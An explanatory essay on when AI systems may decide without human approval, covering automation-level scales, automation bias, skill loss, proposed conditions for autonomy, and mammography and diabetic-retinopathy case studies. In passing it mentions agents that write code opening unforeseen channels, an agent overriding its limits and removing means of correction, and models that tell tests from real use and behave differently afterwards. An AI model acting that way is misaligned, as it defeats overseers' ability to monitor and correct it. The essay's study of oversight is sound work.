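# When AI systems may decide alone, and what their human operators need to know

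## What separates AI assistance from full autonomy

Hospitals, airlines, power companies, armies and government offices now give some high-stakes decisions to machines and keep others for people. The arrangements range from augmentation, in which AI informs or recommends and a person makes each decision, to full autonomy, in which the system decides and acts on each case within set limits without a person approving it first. Machines had such authority before modern AI. Controllers that follow fixed rules have run industrial plants and flown aircraft for decades, and much of what researchers know about working beside an autonomous system comes from the people who supervised these controllers. Here, saying that an AI system or a fixed-rule controller "decides" means only that its output takes effect without anyone's consent.

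Breast screening is a useful example because the whole range from AI assistance to full autonomy can apply to a single decision, whether a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is normal. In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through this programme at 12 sites, where radiologists could choose to use AI software from Vara, a Berlin company whose chief technology officer is Bunk. Doctors found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women, so nearly all the readings confirm that nothing is wrong.

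### One mammogram, four arrangements

The oldest kind of image-reading software marks a region of the image without judging how suspicious it is. The radiologist must inspect both the marked and unmarked areas, since an unmarked area may still be abnormal. The radiologist most needs to know how often the software raises false alarms, which Vara describes as the recurring problem of that generation of tools.

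Newer software recommends an answer. In the German study, it tagged 57% of exams "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist called an exam unsuspicious but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious location, and the radiologist accepted or rejected it. Radiologists rejected about half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologist still decides every case, but now has to weigh the software's opinion and know on which images it tends to be wrong.

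Suppose instead that the software files a "normal" report and the clinic sends it at the end of the day unless a radiologist objects. The radiologist's job changes from reading every exam to choosing which ones to read. To do this, the radiologist needs to know which reports deserve a second look, how much time remains before they are sent, and how to stop one. If a report goes out without an objection, the records don't show whether the radiologist looked and agreed or was too busy to look.

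Finally, the software can report the exam alone, without a doctor. Vara's software has had European certification to do this since September 2026. The doctor now needs to know about the system as a whole: where it may run, which results would reveal a fault, and how to go back to human reading. In the German AI-supported group, radiologists found 20 cancers among exams that the software had tagged normal, which gives an idea of what would be missed if those readings were skipped. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled a version in which no radiologist read the tagged exams, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every exam.

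### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale for such arrangements in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the time, so they described the options between human control and full autonomy. Later authors usually reproduce a shortened version of the scale, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint and criticise in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The right-hand column below applies it to the mammogram.

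| Level | What the computer does | The mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The radiologist reads unaided |
| 2 | Presents all the options | Adds little: the only options are "normal" and "suspicious" |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Adds little, for the same reason |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software tags the exam "normal"; the radiologist reads and reports it |
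| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A drafted report goes out when the radiologist clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed time unless the person vetoes | The report goes out at the end of the day unless the radiologist stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The report goes out and the radiologist receives a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The radiologist can look the report up |
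| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own criteria call for it | The radiologist hears only of exams that the software selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The report goes out and no radiologist has any part in it |

Augmentation ends at level 5, and full autonomy begins at level 6, where the person's approval is no longer necessary. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a human as in the loop when the system needs their intervention to complete its task, and as on the loop when the system proceeds freely under their supervision and they can intervene. A person out of the loop has no part in individual decisions. The radiologist is on the loop at level 6, and at level 7 only if there is still time to withdraw the report.

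The scale has no level for software that marks suspicious regions, because such software helps people see rather than choose. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", a restriction that later users forgot. Sheridan himself said he was surprised by how seriously people took the levels.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens filled much of this gap with a model that separates four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and rates the automation of each. Marking regions automates part of the analysis and leaves the choice and the action to the doctor. A "normal" tag automates more of the analysis and proposes a choice. Under the veto arrangement the machine also chooses and acts, but the doctor can interrupt it. Autonomous reading removes that option. The three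 researchers also proposed that designers first consider the effects on people: their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors are secondary criteria.

The harm an error does depends heavily on which functions the machine performs. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that mistakes an unarmed person for a threat. If the system only flags people, a guard reviews the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software is part of a weapon that selects and engages its own targets, the same mistake may kill someone before anybody can intervene.

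Some set-ups are still hard to rate for autonomy. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, compares studies in which the most common design replaces one of the two radiologists with AI and has a human specialist settle any disagreement. The AI assesses every exam but never decides the result alone.

### What a signature proves

The four functions help explain how a human can sign off on a decision with very little control over it. The signature belongs to the choice function, and if software has already gathered the evidence, ranked the options and filled in a default answer, the signer chooses from what the software supplied. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other has no independent way to know what they were. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader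 gives office examples in which a recruiter reviews a shortlist, a credit officer reviews a risk score, and a procurement director reviews a ranked list of suppliers. Each signs, and may never look at the applicant or supplier that the software ranked near the bottom. Bader offers these as illustrations, without data on how often this happens.

A mammogram can also reach the doctor with an AI's assessment attached. Grand Challenge, a register of medical imaging products, lists the outputs of Vara's software as a draft report, marked regions, a score and recommendations on triage and cancer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which found that people agree with an AI's answer more readily if they see it before forming their own. The German safety net guards against this by showing nothing until the radiologist has read the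 exam. The "normal" tag is in the worklist from the start, so it gives no such protection.

It is hard to say whether the tag influenced the radiologists. They spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal and 30 seconds on exams with no tag. They may have deferred to the tag, or clearly normal images may simply be quicker to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not time the readings done without the software. About 5% of the exams tagged normal in the AI-supported group still went to a consensus conference, which may show that radiologists were willing to disagree with the tag. However, in more than half of that group only one of the two radiologists was using the software, so the objection may often have come from the one who never saw the tag.

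The worry behind these figures is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. For example, a radiologist might skim an image because it was tagged "normal" and miss a small tumour. Wood and Rebera list automation bias among several reasons why a person in or on the loop may be unable to intervene. Others are a poor understanding of the system, too many steps to follow, and human reaction time, which is too slow to stop a high-frequency trade.

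A person with the authority to reject a machine's decision has real control only if they also have evidence that the machine did not select, enough time and competence to judge it, and a practical way to enforce a different decision. Bader suggests that companies record what the software ranked, filtered and set as the default, as well as who approved the result. An auditor could then see how much choice the person had left when they signed.

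### Who remains when nobody approves

"Autonomy" has two everyday meanings, and people discussing AI often conflate them. Johnson and colleagues call one self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. Software that clears mammograms alone is self-sufficient at one classification but not self-directed, because people decided which disease it looks for, which women to invite and how many missed cancers are tolerable. Software agents built on language models have more latitude, since they work out their own intermediate steps, but a user still gives them the task.

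Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The robot cars in a US military research agency's Urban Challenge were built to drive a given course by themselves, but they might still have been nowhere near able to go to the shop for groceries. A claim of full autonomy therefore means little unless the task is specified.

Calling a system autonomous also leaves open who supervises it. Someone sets its operating limits, which are the stated conditions, such as places, patients or tasks, in which it may act. Vara's certificate covers organised screening and excludes women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026), and any exam that the software does not classify as clearly normal goes to at least one radiologist. Handing a case to a person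 is called escalation. Monitoring software tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the whole site to human reading if the figures leave set bounds. The radiologists who then resume the work are the fallback, meaning the person or mechanism that brings about a safe outcome when the system cannot continue. Auditors can also review earlier "normal" results when a cancer appears between screening rounds.

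Most of this supervision relies on results combined across many exams. A falling detection rate can reveal a fault over time, but it will not catch one woman's missed tumour on the day of her exam.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Falling back on people also assumes that they can still do the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines this ability, writing mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. In her account, designers see the operator (the person who runs, supervises or takes over from the system) as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the machine does the routine work, and the operator watches it and steps in for the rare hard cases.

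Taking over from a machine takes skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Bainbridge reasoned that an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again. This decline in a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over is called skill loss. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. The supervisors of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and she doubted that later generations could have the same skills.

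The person who takes over also lacks a current understanding of the plant. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act on an alarm immediately doesn't have that time. The alarm also probably means something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has less.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, which raises the question of who would notice a broken one. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She ended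 with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her paper is a short argument with few measurements, and it applies more strongly in some settings than in others. Where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, she recommended automatic shutdown, so that the operator never has to take over. Mammography differs from her pattern in another way, because nobody has to take over within seconds and radiologists would keep reading every exam that the software does not clear. In the German data those exams are 43% of the total, and cancer is more than twice as common among them as in screening overall (about 14 per 1,000 against 6), so radiologists would probably still get practice on difficult images. Staffing looks like the harder problem, because a site that went back to full human reading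 would suddenly have more than twice as many exams to read.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, whose users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention, a condition known as approval fatigue. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and researchers are still measuring how large the effects on attention and skill are.

One possible remedy is to leave some of the work to the person. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes experiments with intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved. But Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She preferred having operators take manual control for a short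 time in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies more than set responses.

Practice of this kind maintains skill at the task, but an operator also needs system literacy, a working knowledge of what a particular system does, when it fails, how its failures show and how to intervene. A radiologist who reads mammograms very well may still not know, for instance, that new X-ray equipment can change the software's accuracy, which figures would show the change, or how to return the site to human reading. System literacy does not require understanding the model's inner workings, which even the developers of large machine-learning systems cannot fully trace. Wood and Rebera argue that people with well-trained judgement can use such opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about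 how the systems function. Operators also depend on failures being visible. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

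## Proposed conditions for letting a machine decide alone

Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise automation, but did not say when an organisation may do without human supervision. Later authors have proposed answers that range from a performance threshold to a ban. The choice matters most in high-stakes systems. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines these as systems where errors have severe consequences, uncertainty or time pressure is high, and people have little chance to reverse a mistake.

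### A threshold: clearly better than a human

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) apply research on industrial automation to machine learning. Like Bainbridge, they start from the finding that people supervise automation badly, but they focus on complacency, in which an operator who sees a system succeed day after day stops checking it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that experts become complacent as well as novices, and that practice does not remove the problem. Adding a second person helps little, because people who share a monitoring task each tend to do less of it. Operators do stay alert when the machine is visibly unreliable.

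If this is right, the most dangerous system is one that is nearly always correct but still makes serious mistakes, because operators stay alert when a system is poor and are seldom needed when it is almost perfect. Zerilli and colleagues therefore accept a machine for high-stakes decisions, with few exceptions, only if it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. They apply the same rule to machines that only give advice, because a person who always defers to a recommendation has in practice handed over the decision. If no system is good enough to make the whole decision, designers can split it, automate only the parts where a system meets the standard, and leave a person real work on the rest.

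Their example of a good split comes from New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about 2 million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned to use software that would accept simple claims by itself and pass the others to staff. The software could never refuse a claim, so its mistakes might cost the scheme money but would not leave an injured person without cover. Letting software make only one of two possible decisions alone is safe only if getting that decision wrong is less harmful than getting the other wrong. Vara's breast-screening software can also clear a woman but not recall her, but a wrong clearance is more harmful than a wrong recall.

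The threshold compares a machine with a person, but most organisations can also use the two together. If they make different mistakes, the pair can outperform either one alone, even when the machine is worse than an expert. Complacency may also be easier to reduce than Zerilli and colleagues assume. They cite an experiment in which making people accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias, and they think that planting known errors to keep reviewers alert looks promising. It is also unclear what the machine has to be better at. They mention software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, but forecasting a court's ruling is a different skill from deciding the case well.

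### A ban on fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI agents on five levels and argue that developers should not build fully autonomous ones, which are at the top. At the first level, a program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model picks between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses which tools to run, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The user and the developer give up more control at each higher level.

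Mitchell and colleagues then rate how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. They find that it raises the risk to nine and has both benefits and risks for the other five. Security is the clearest example. Developers who control what code an agent can reach can stop it from communicating with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may create a channel that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against such risks. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

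"Fully autonomous" has a narrow meaning in this argument. Software that clears mammograms on its own only chooses between two paths, so it sits near the bottom of the scale and the ban would not cover it. The top of the scale includes any agent that creates and runs code, but the paper's definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that writes code inside a sealed test environment fits the scale's description but not the definition. The ratings are based on research, surveys and product marketing, not on measurements of how often harm occurs.

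*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites some more recent evidence of benefit from the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a US military research competition whose rules prohibited human involvement. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found, and discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software.

A deeper objection is that people can give up control of a machine's steps and still control what they care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People keep control if they can change their goals, observe what is happening and intervene strongly enough to correct it. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that an agent able to override its limits might also take away these means of correction. The remaining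 disagreement would be about whether something outside the agent can still enforce the limits.

### Shared control

Pöhler, Flegel and colleagues, in *Keeping the human in the loop*, reviewed 85 publications on control rooms, such as those that run power grids and emergency services. They argue that operators now face more data and alarms than they can handle, so some automation is necessary. But automation erodes operators' skills, works poorly in situations its designers did not foresee, and cannot weigh competing moral claims. The law also generally holds a person or organisation responsible. They conclude that machines should do the routine, data-heavy work while people make the critical decisions, with the machine doing less as a situation becomes more stressful or uncertain.

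Some of their own evidence conflicts with their proposal. They cite research in which routine performance improved as automation increased, as long as the automation was reliable, and they accept that a person who second-guesses a very reliable system may make the result worse. Handing control back under stress also recreates the problem Bainbridge described, in which the operator who has to take over is out of practice.

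Even advice can fail under time pressure. Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. A controller who cannot understand the recommendation in time may ignore it, or follow it without knowing the reason for it. The case for shared control is stronger when the person has steady work of their own and enough time to do it. Zerilli and colleagues recommend a similar division of work.

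### When a reviewer reduces errors

These positions differ partly over how much a human reviewer adds. For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic gives an answer. Suppose the system errs at rate *e*, the reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors, and the reviewer wrongly reverses a share *f* of its correct outputs. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always makes it right, so:

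final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table shows 10,000 decisions by two imaginary systems. The same reviewer checks both, catching 50% of errors and wrongly reversing 2% of correct outputs.

| | System errs 10% of the time | System errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 500 | 100 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer wrongly reverses | 180 | 196 |
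| Errors after review | 680 (6.8%) | 296 (2.96%) |

Review lowers the error rate only when *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.8% here, so the reviewer reduces the weaker system's errors but increases the stronger one's.

Complacency does not necessarily move this break-even point. A reviewer who is half as attentive might catch 25% of errors and wrongly reverse 1% of correct outputs, which leaves the point at 3.8%. Review then helps a weak system less and harms a strong one less. Complacency weakens the case for review only if it reduces the reviewer's catches by a larger proportion than the wrongful reversals.

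The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall, for example, should not count the same. With the stronger system, the reviewer removes 100 errors and adds 196. The review may still be worthwhile if the removed errors do, on average, more than about twice as much harm as the added ones.

A test can also overstate *d*. A reviewer who catches half of the errors planted in a test may catch fewer of the system's own if the same cases mislead both. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the reviewer's miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer and the system fail independently. If the ratio were 1.5, the reviewer in the example would miss 75% of the system's errors instead of 50%, and the weaker system's final error rate would be 9.3%, barely below its 10% error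 rate alone.

Some reasons for involving people have nothing to do with accuracy. The formula does not show who is responsible for a mistake. It also gives no weight to a person's interest in having another person decide, which some laws protect with a right to human review. Finally, a criminal sentence expresses public condemnation, and it is doubtful that an algorithm could do this even if it were as accurate as a judge.

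### Conditions proposed in 2026

Ghanem's framework for software security sets autonomy for each action instead of for a whole system. For instance, a testing tool may attack an isolated copy of a system on its own but needs a person's approval to attack the live version. The framework is a conceptual proposal and is not based on a new experiment.

**Reversible actions.** Ghanem gives the most weight to whether people can undo an action, because a reversible mistake may waste time or money but does no lasting harm. For example, security software might block a suspicious internet address on its own if the block expires automatically. Many high-stakes decisions fail this test. A tumour can grow for months before a clinic withdraws a wrong "normal" report.

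One proposed condition is an independent check on the system's results. If the system errs in 10% of decisions and an independent checker misses half of all errors, 5% of decisions contain an error that gets through. When the same cases are difficult for both, the true figure is higher by the covariance between their failures. Ghanem argues that AI models trained on similar data have difficulty with the same cases, so a second company's model may be a weak check.

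Early evidence on majority voting is mixed. Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI agents wrote many versions of the same program. A majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, by Nogueira and colleagues, voting among five models achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors had been independent. Ghanem prefers fixed-rule tools and mathematical proofs for the faults they can detect, although neither can show whether people specified the right goal.

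**Too little time for competent review.** Nobody can approve each response to an attack that unfolds in seconds, so Ghanem proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the machine may take. Even then, the machine may take an action only if it is reversible or has an independent check.

One proposed condition is that there are too many decisions for people to review properly. Ghanem predicts that when high volume causes approval fatigue, letting the machine act and auditing a sample would catch more errors than having people approve every action, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Overload is also a reason to hire more reviewers, so on its own it is a weak argument for autonomy.

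One proposed condition is **proven performance at lower autonomy**. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, treats every system as unproven on each new type of task, however capable it is elsewhere. The system gains autonomy one tier at a time. The first promotion requires at least three work cycles without a critical error, the second at least five and the third at least eight. One critical error lowers the tier immediately, and any team member can trigger a demotion. Bara has not tested the framework in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates. Utah's programme for AI prescription renewals also uses a staged release.

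A good record under supervision is limited evidence of reliability. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 3,000 consecutive cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, so eight work cycles may reveal little about rare failures. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that general-purpose models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so good behaviour in a trial may not continue afterwards.

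### One matrix, two tasks

Bara turns these ideas into a delegation matrix, a table that matches the features of a task to a tier of autonomy. At tier 1, a person does the work with AI help. At tier 2, the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it. At tier 3, people check a sample afterwards. At tier 4, the AI works within set limits and people handle exceptions. A separate category is for tasks that AI may not do.

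The example below applies the matrix to writing unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of software works) and to clearing mammograms. The unit test ratings mostly follow Bara's illustration, while the mammogram ratings are a plausible reading of the criteria.

| | Writing unit tests | Clearing mammograms as normal |
|---|---|---|
| How well defined the task is | High | High |
| How easily someone can check the result | High: a computer can run the tests | Medium: it takes a radiologist or later follow-up |
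| Harm from an error | Low | High |
| Capability shown on this task | Mature | Established |
| Highest tier | 4 | 1 |

The imaginary team in Bara's illustration keeps its unit tests at tier 3 after four months of using AI. This fits the promotion rules, since a task needs at least 32 weeks to climb from tier 1 to tier 4 with two-week cycles.

Even with the best ratings for capability and ease of checking, mammography could reach only tier 2, because the matrix requires full human review for every high-harm task. Ghanem's rules would also require human approval, since a mammogram leaves enough time for it. European certification nevertheless allows Vara's software to report mammograms on its own.

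The two approaches conflict because Bara considers how bad a single error could be, while Zerilli and colleagues compare the machine's errors with those people would make. By the second standard, a machine that outperforms people does the most good on high-harm tasks. Bara wrote mainly for software and office teams, which can usually keep a reviewer. The matrix is a sensible default for them, but it cannot identify the high-stakes cases in which removing the reviewer would save lives.

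### Who has to accept the arrangement

Even a system that meets all these conditions needs people to accept it, and regulators, operators and the public may disagree. A regulator decides whether to permit the system, usually based on evidence about performance. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a project to buy a simulator and measure how operators perform in control rooms, partly to inform its decisions on new designs. Where no regulator has to approve a system, as with many software agents, the developer or the customer sets the limits.

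Operators' attitudes vary by occupation and by what the automation does. Flegel, Wessel and colleagues (*Autonomy and Safety*, 2023) surveyed 155 control-room operators in emergency response, public utilities and maritime traffic. Most liked working with technology, but attitudes varied more among the maritime operators. Operators' views of autonomy were related more to their desire for new solutions than to any safety benefit they expected. Their enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe, though it may help predict whether they will use it.

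Pöhler and colleagues describe similar differences in their review. Emergency operators tend to welcome software that filters and ranks alerts. Operators of power grids and other utilities accept automation for routine monitoring but want a person to supervise major changes.

Air traffic controllers who answered Svensson and Peukert's questionnaire in *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control* expected automation to increase their workload and to reduce both safety and their awareness of the situation. They also did not want to become the backup for an automated system. That reluctance matters for any design that relies on them as the fallback, because skilled people may not want the job even if a regulator requires an operator to be present.

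There is less evidence about public acceptance. Pöhler and colleagues cite studies of human–robot interaction that suggest growing acceptance of autonomous machines in routine tasks. Those findings may not apply to a patient whose mammogram no doctor has read.

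## AI that reads medical images without a doctor

Since 2018, software has read some American patients' eye photographs with no specialist looking at them. In April of that year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Early treatment can prevent much of the blindness that retinopathy causes, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The software's maker, IDx, aimed it at primary care offices, which these patients already visit but where doctors may not feel able to judge a retina themselves.

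### The trial behind the authorisation

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care practices. The practices' own staff photographed each person's eyes and ran the software. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic photographs with a different camera, and a scan that shows swelling. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these better images without knowing the software's result. They looked for more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina, because US guidelines recommend considering treatment from that point on. IDx, the company Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

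After discussions with the FDA, the researchers set two targets in advance. They wanted a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the software detects) of 85% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears) of 82.5%. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The raw counts below cover the 819 people for whom both the software and the expert readers gave an answer.

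| Software's result | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |

About 1 in 23 people whom the software cleared had disease that needed attention, and just over a quarter of the positive results were false alarms. Most of the missed cases were less advanced. The software detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most severe form, and 47 of the 51 whose photographs or scans showed a threat to their sight.

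The sensitivity figure is less certain than it looks. The formal test was only for whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The threshold that Zerilli and colleagues proposed also requires the software to make considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading scale. These figures favour the software by a wide margin, but those doctors saw different patients, and the trial did not have ophthalmologists examine its participants.

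### What the camera operator still has to know

None of the operators had photographed an eye before. They attended one four-hour session, which taught them how to take the images, improve poor ones and submit them, but not how to recognise retinopathy. They had no further training during the trial.

IDx could ask so little of operators because it had built the expertise into the software. One algorithm does a photographer's job of checking, within seconds, whether the images show the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If a set fails, the operator learns whether the problem is the framing or the image quality. After three failed attempts, the operator gives drops that widen the pupils and tries up to three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops. The software produced a result for 96.1% of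 the people whom the experts could grade. Separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, as an eye specialist would, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result.

The operator still has to position the patient and know when to try again, when to use eye drops and what to do if the system gives no result. The FDA requires makers of this type of device to supply a training programme and test how the training affects users' performance, according to *IDx-DR*, Innolitics' copy of the agency's decision summary.

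Results were much worse in a German diabetes hospital where operators used no drops and could not retake photographs after the software had rejected a set. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied 875 inpatients there. Operators could not get images from 10.5% of patients, and the software could not analyse the images of another 26.1%. The patients it could assess averaged 46 years old, and those whose images it rejected averaged 61, so a clinic that skips the drops will tend to get results for fewer of its older patients. The comparison with the American trial is not exact, because the German study included people with treated retinopathy and children as young as eight, and used a second type of camera for some patients.

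Practice also affected image quality. On a medical student's first day as operator, 46.9% of the images were unusable, and by the fourth day none were. After a break of 196 days, 18.8% were unusable. This is one person's record, but it suggests that the skills gained in four hours of training may fade in a clinic that rarely uses the camera. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since simplified the task. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version that uses a handheld camera and needs one image per eye instead of two.

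### Limits on use, and what follows a result

The FDA allows IDx-DR only for adults who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with the Topcon NW400 camera. After a positive result, the clinic must refer the patient to an eye specialist immediately. If the test gives no result, the clinic must retest or refer the patient, because whatever spoils the image, such as a cataract, may need treatment. After a negative result, the patient should have another test in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. The maker must notify the FDA before releasing any software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

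The FDA warns that the test covers no other disease. In the trial, the software gave a negative result to six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 people with deposits or tissue loss that can indicate macular degeneration. IDx did not design it to find either condition, but a patient who takes a negative result as proof of healthy eyes may put off the examination that would find them.

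A referral helps only if the patient goes to the appointment. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a randomised trial in which 16 of the 25 young people with a positive AI result (64%) saw an eye-care provider within six months and nine did not. In the comparison group, which had no AI test, 22% went. The 25 had just learned of a likely problem, while the others were only due a routine check, so part of the benefit may be that a positive result gives people a reason to go.

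Later accuracy figures depend on the patients and on the standard of comparison. Hunfeld and colleagues found that the software rated retinopathy as more severe than an eye examination did in 41.0% of the patients it could assess, and as less severe in 4.8%. Doctors may miss disease in a direct examination, but ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs disagreed with the software in the same direction about as often. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR detected 99.3% of the cases that needed referral, but it flagged 332 of 758 people, while the expert graders found only 142 such cases. In a Dutch evaluation described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. Overrating the disease is safer for a patient than underrating it, but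 it fills specialists' appointments with people who do not need them.

Use is still limited. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using its system. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023.

### How Vara's software clears a mammogram

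Vara's certification of September 2026 brings autonomy into programmes where doctors already read every image, which changes the harm a missed case does. A German woman whose cancer Vara's software misses would otherwise have had her images read by two radiologists, whereas an American whose retinopathy IDx-DR misses might otherwise have had no examination at all.

The software gives each exam a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious), also using earlier mammograms if the clinic has them. It treats exams below a cut-off as normal. For the German study described earlier, the cut-off was based on past screening data and put about 60% of exams in the normal group on average. No cut-off is the natural choice, since a higher one saves radiologists more work but misses more cancers. This trade-off helps explain why AI software correctly identified anywhere from 17% to 91% of normal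 mammograms in the triage studies covered by *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence*.

VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), which reproduces the company's press release, reports that Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, also sets this operating point for each site. Vara compares the arrangement to an autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take back control. The comparison is limited because a pilot who takes over can still correct the flight, while exams that the software cleared before the alert stay cleared unless someone goes back to them.

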